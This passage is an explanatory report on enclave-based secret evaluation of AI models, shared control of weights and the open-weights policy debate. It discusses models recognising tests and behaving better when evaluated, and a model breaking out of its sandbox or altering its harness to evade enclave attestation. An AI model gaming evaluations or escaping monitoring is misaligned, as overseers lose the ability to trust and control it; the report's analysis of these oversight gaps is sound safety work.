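These gaps matter more because Google was both the model owner and the cloud provider, so AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from the company that ran the machine. The hardware should still stop a cloud provider that acts without the chip manufacturer's help. But AVERI's assurance about what the hardware was running came through Google's services. Google had also built the operating system, which was running code that Google had not fully shown.

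The 2024 pilot was better in this respect. Microsoft supplied the cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the attestation services, while others supplied the model and data. Trask and colleagues wrote at the time that anyone could run an attestation service, "but you need to trust that provider". Google could also use another company's cloud, but it would then rely on a competitor's data centre to protect its weights.

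Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts. The enclave also protects against the accident that evaluators have most reason to expect, in which prompts sent through an API are logged and later used for training. Gemini's server exchanged data through a channel that connects programs on the same machine, which also makes an accidental leak less likely. The paper does not explain what would have stopped the uninspected code from opening another connection. If Google had wanted to cheat, it would have had several possible ways to do so, and AVERI could not have checked them all.

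Physical security also depended on Google, which controlled the data centre. In 2025, researchers disclosed practical attacks on enclaves that require physical access to the machine, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats guarded data centres as safer.

The paper lists its lead author, Andrew Trask, under both Google and OpenMined, and half of its thirty authors under Google. OpenMined also names Google among its early funders. MINT Research reports that Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. Anyone can inspect PySyft's public code. It is harder to check the partners' judgement that the remaining gaps were acceptable, and all the partners had an interest in the pilot's success.

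### Bigger models and models that notice tests

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but the largest models do not. Storing just the weights of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take 1,000 gigabytes, or at least thirteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Trask and colleagues name clusters of machines with encrypted connections as the next step. In 2024 the OpenMined team had already warned that the timing of traffic between GPUs might reveal proprietary information about a model.

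Nobody has yet hidden all the sensitive code while also checking it. In 2024 the participants could read everything, including the architecture. In 2026 Google kept some code hidden, but nobody could verify all of it. Both pilots also tested only a model's answers to prompts, while some evaluations need more, such as studying the activations inside the model. Bucknall and colleagues had already criticised the 2024 demonstration for using only benchmarks.

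Keeping the prompts secret from Google doesn't stop Gemini from recognising a test, since the model has to read them. A sudden request for instructions to make a nerve agent may look like a test even to a model that has never seen the wording before. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, treats a model's ability to work out and use facts about its deployment setting as a prerequisite for scheming. A model with this ability might behave better under test than with ordinary users. Double-blind evaluation makes it harder for a developer to train a model on particular questions, but evaluators still have to write prompts that resemble real use.

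### Would an enclave stop a model that changed its sandbox?

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. They write that if a model tried to change its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the software that runs it), the hash would no longer match and the instance "would immediately come to a halt".

The mechanism they describe measures software as it loads, so a later change in memory doesn't alter the original hash. They explain that an enclave must have remote login switched off because an administrator could otherwise log in and change the code after the signed hash had been sent. A model that broke out of its sandbox might be able to do the same. The mechanism gives even less assurance about the weights, because Google streamed them into the enclave separately and the paper doesn't list them among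 the measured software layers.

To stop such a model, the enclave would have to keep measuring the software while it ran, and something beyond the model's reach would have to shut the machine down when a hash changed. The paper describes neither safeguard. If the model had altered the stored software, attestation could help after a restart, because the new hashes would not match and the owner and evaluator could refuse to send in their secrets again. Blocking network access would also limit the damage.

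An enclave could make a dangerous model harder to supervise, because encrypted memory hides the model's activity from the host. Trask and colleagues note that the host can still switch the enclave off. However, the host would need a monitor inside the enclave, or some other warning, to know when to do so.

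## Shared control as an alternative to open weights

OpenMined's pilots used enclaves to keep a test secret. Its 2024 comments to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, proposed using them more ambitiously, to let people outside a company help decide what anyone may do with its model. NTIA had asked that February for views on powerful models whose weights are widely available. OpenMined's comments are Strahm's response on open weights, which Beers and Toner date to 2023, probably because the docket number includes that year. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* reprints part of the response.

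The comments describe the choice between open and closed models as a question of whom to trust. A company that keeps its weights private decides alone what counts as misuse, while publishing them leaves that decision to everyone who downloads the model. The comments offer a third option, in which the company loads the model into an enclave that runs only the uses a chosen group has approved.

### Who gets to approve a use

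In one example, Company A shares control of its model with a national regulator and an ethics committee. Each of the three applies its own definition of misuse, and the enclave allows a use, such as fine-tuning, only if at least two of them approve. Company A could therefore be outvoted on its own model, whereas the owner in OpenMined's pilots could always refuse.

The group could also include thousands of voters, with a set percentage needed to approve a use. At the loosest extreme, any two people in a country of millions could approve one. OpenMined argues that such a model "would feel open-source because use would almost never be denied", especially if automatic review made decisions seem instant. At the other extreme, OpenMined still calls a model closed if a company shares control of it with only one partner.

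An illustrative calculation shows what the loosest rule would cost. Suppose someone requests a harmful use, and each voter has a probability *p* of wrongly approving it, independently of the others. With three bodies and *p* = 1%, the chance that at least two approve is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. Sharing control has cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. Now let a million people vote, and make each of them a thousand times more careful than the three bodies, so that *p* is 1 in 100,000. On average ten of them will wrongly approve, and the chance that at least two do is

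$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}\approx 1-11e^{-10}\approx 0.9995$$

or about 99.95%. A rule loose enough to feel open therefore gives little protection. The calculation has all million people look at the request, but an applicant could get much the same result by asking around until two people said yes.

Requiring thirty approvals instead of two would reduce the chance of an honest mistake leading to approval to about one in four million. But thirty accomplices could still approve anything they liked. Errors in small groups may not be independent either. If the regulator, the committee and the company all rely on the same misleading application, they may all make the same mistake, and at worst the error rate goes back to 1%.

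The enclave also controls only the copy of the model inside it. Company A trained the model and would normally have other copies, so the vote would bind its customers but not the company, unless it deleted those copies or the law stopped it from using them.

A popular chatbot also gets too many requests for people to vote on each one. Voters would have to approve kinds of use, and software would have to decide which requests fell within them. The protection would then depend mostly on that software, as it does when a company filters requests to its own API. Shared control would still change who writes the filter's rules, which helps if the worry is that companies have too much power, but it does less to address the worry that filters fail.

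### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate database

A model's useful and dangerous abilities come together. The second proposal in the comments would separate them with a design like DeepMind's Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, or RETRO. An ordinary language model stores what it has learned in its weights. RETRO also searches a text database for relevant passages to use when generating text. According to OpenMined, this let DeepMind match the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a model one twenty-fifth the size.

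People can see which passages such a model has fetched, and they can edit or remove rows of the database or replace it entirely. According to the comments, replacing it takes minutes to hours on a single ordinary processor, while retraining a model takes weeks to months on many GPUs. A company worried about biological weapons could therefore remove biology from the database and publish everything else. It could also keep the biology database in an enclave, where one group would approve its uses and another would do the same for cybersecurity.

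However, deleting biology texts from the database does not change the network's weights. A network trained to predict biology texts will probably have learned some biology, and even one a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3 has several billion parameters. The company would also have to keep the material out of training, then test whether this had worked.

Another problem is that someone who has downloaded the model and collected the missing biology papers could attach them as quickly as a company can attach a new database. Users could also fine-tune the published part. The method looks best suited to facts that are hard to find elsewhere, and much weaker for malware, because a model that reasons well about code may not need to look anything up.

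A later description of the idea also left out an important detail. OpenMined's *Open Horizons* welcomes a report by the think tank Demos and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that featured both proposals. It describes the second as retrieval-augmented generation, which usually means giving an ordinary model some extra text to read. The NTIA comments had expressly distinguished RETRO from this method. An ordinary model has its knowledge in its weights, so removing the extra text would separate very little of that knowledge from the model.

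### What open weights offer

An evaluator can hide test questions from a developer most simply by downloading the model and running it on a computer with no network connection. The Gemini pilot needed special hardware to approach that level of secrecy, and AVERI still had to trust code it could not inspect.

Open weights also let researchers study a model's internals without asking for access. NTIA's chapter on policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, collects arguments from the public comments. EleutherAI told the agency that open weights let many more people work on safety than the few inside industry labs. Another group of researchers called weights "essential" for several kinds of work on interpretability, security and safety.

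Researchers can modify an open model too. They can remove its safeguards to see what it would do without them, which the ASPIRE paper said evaluators should be able to do. They can also improve it. One comment to NTIA describes researchers who used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

Downloaded weights don't change, so other people can repeat a test years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model from sale. They usually can't repeat the training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders can't fully check what these models learned from.

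Finally, people can use open weights without anyone's permission. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. Without a signal, they could not use a model in an enclave in a distant data centre, whatever its voting rule. The farmers' model is small and poses little security risk, but dependence on a gatekeeper also affects users of the largest models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its newest models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time and switched the models off for everyone. A customer running a downloaded model could have continued to use it.

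### A release that nobody can undo

The same episode shows that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, since Anthropic could not have switched off copies on other people's computers. More than 200 organisations argued for publishing anyway in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell the chips, cloud computing or software used to run open models.

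Much of the letter is about lower costs, competition and freedom from a single supplier. It also makes a security argument. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If many people can examine a model, they will find more of its flaws, as has often happened with open-source software.

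The comparison with software works for finding flaws but less well for fixing them. Users of a repaired open-source program have good reason to install the new version, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old one. Microsoft and the other signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

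*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains why safeguards inside the model do not solve this. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the safeguards away at little cost, and well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. Licences are also hard to enforce. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes even though its licence banned this. Some harm is well established. NTIA notes that people already use small open models to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults.

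The disagreement is largely about when to act. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", because early restrictions would have definite downsides while the dangers they are meant to prevent are uncertain. Özcan and colleagues reply that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake. For most products, a regulator can wait for evidence and then order a recall, but with open weights the evidence may arrive when a recall is no longer possible. This is a strong reason to test models before release, though it doesn't show that any particular model is too dangerous to publish.

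Özcan and colleagues propose another middle path, in which developers open a model only as far as its demonstrated safety allows. A commenter quoted by NTIA similarly suggested starting with controlled access and releasing the weights only after a long enough period without serious harm. Unlike shared control, both approaches would eventually give researchers the weights of models that meet their safety conditions. They also keep the decision reversible for longer than immediate publication does.

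### US policy and the narrowing gap

NTIA received 332 comments and reported to the president in July 2024. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) had urged this focus.

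NTIA classified structured access as a possible restriction on open weights, whereas OpenMined had proposed its version as a way to resolve the dispute over them. NTIA's classification is fair if a law requires companies to use an enclave instead of publishing weights. Such a law might also face a First Amendment challenge, since some commenters argued that publishing weights is protected speech.

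The government has since chosen voluntary testing. In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it invites developers to give it up to 30 days' access to certain models before other trusted partners get them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order bars the use of these testing provisions to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

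It is unclear whether the arrangement covers open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the White House planned in early August to exempt them. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The government had still not published the framework in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Mozilla says that Washington also debated banning open weights and decided against it.

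NTIA wanted the government to monitor, among other things, how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured this on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The gap seems to have narrowed since then, though the measures differ. Raschka counts only publicly released models, so open models may be further behind the labs' best private ones.

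This limits what shared control can achieve. If a group refuses a dangerous use of a closed model, an open model may be able to do the same thing three to seven months later without anyone's permission. The delay could still be valuable, for instance by allowing time to repair software before attackers have a model that can find its flaws. Lasting protection would require control over open releases too, and as NTIA points out, American restrictions would not remove the risk if other countries kept releasing open models.

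### The forecast of two to three years

The comments admitted that no complete system existed in 2024. They predicted that, "with proper investment", both proposals could be ready for production-scale use in two to three years, which means roughly between spring 2026 and spring 2027.

Enclave technology has advanced substantially. Beers and Toner wrote in early 2025 that the basic research problems were solved but that the largest models would need "significant engineering work". By August 2026, the Gemini pilot had put a small commercial model in an enclave.

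Neither of OpenMined's enclave trials let a regulator or a panel of citizens vote on how the public used a model, and neither tried to separate a model from its dangerous knowledge. Work on the system of shared control has therefore barely begun, although the enclave itself is close to the comments' timetable for small models. Someone would also have to choose the voters, which the comments left to governments.
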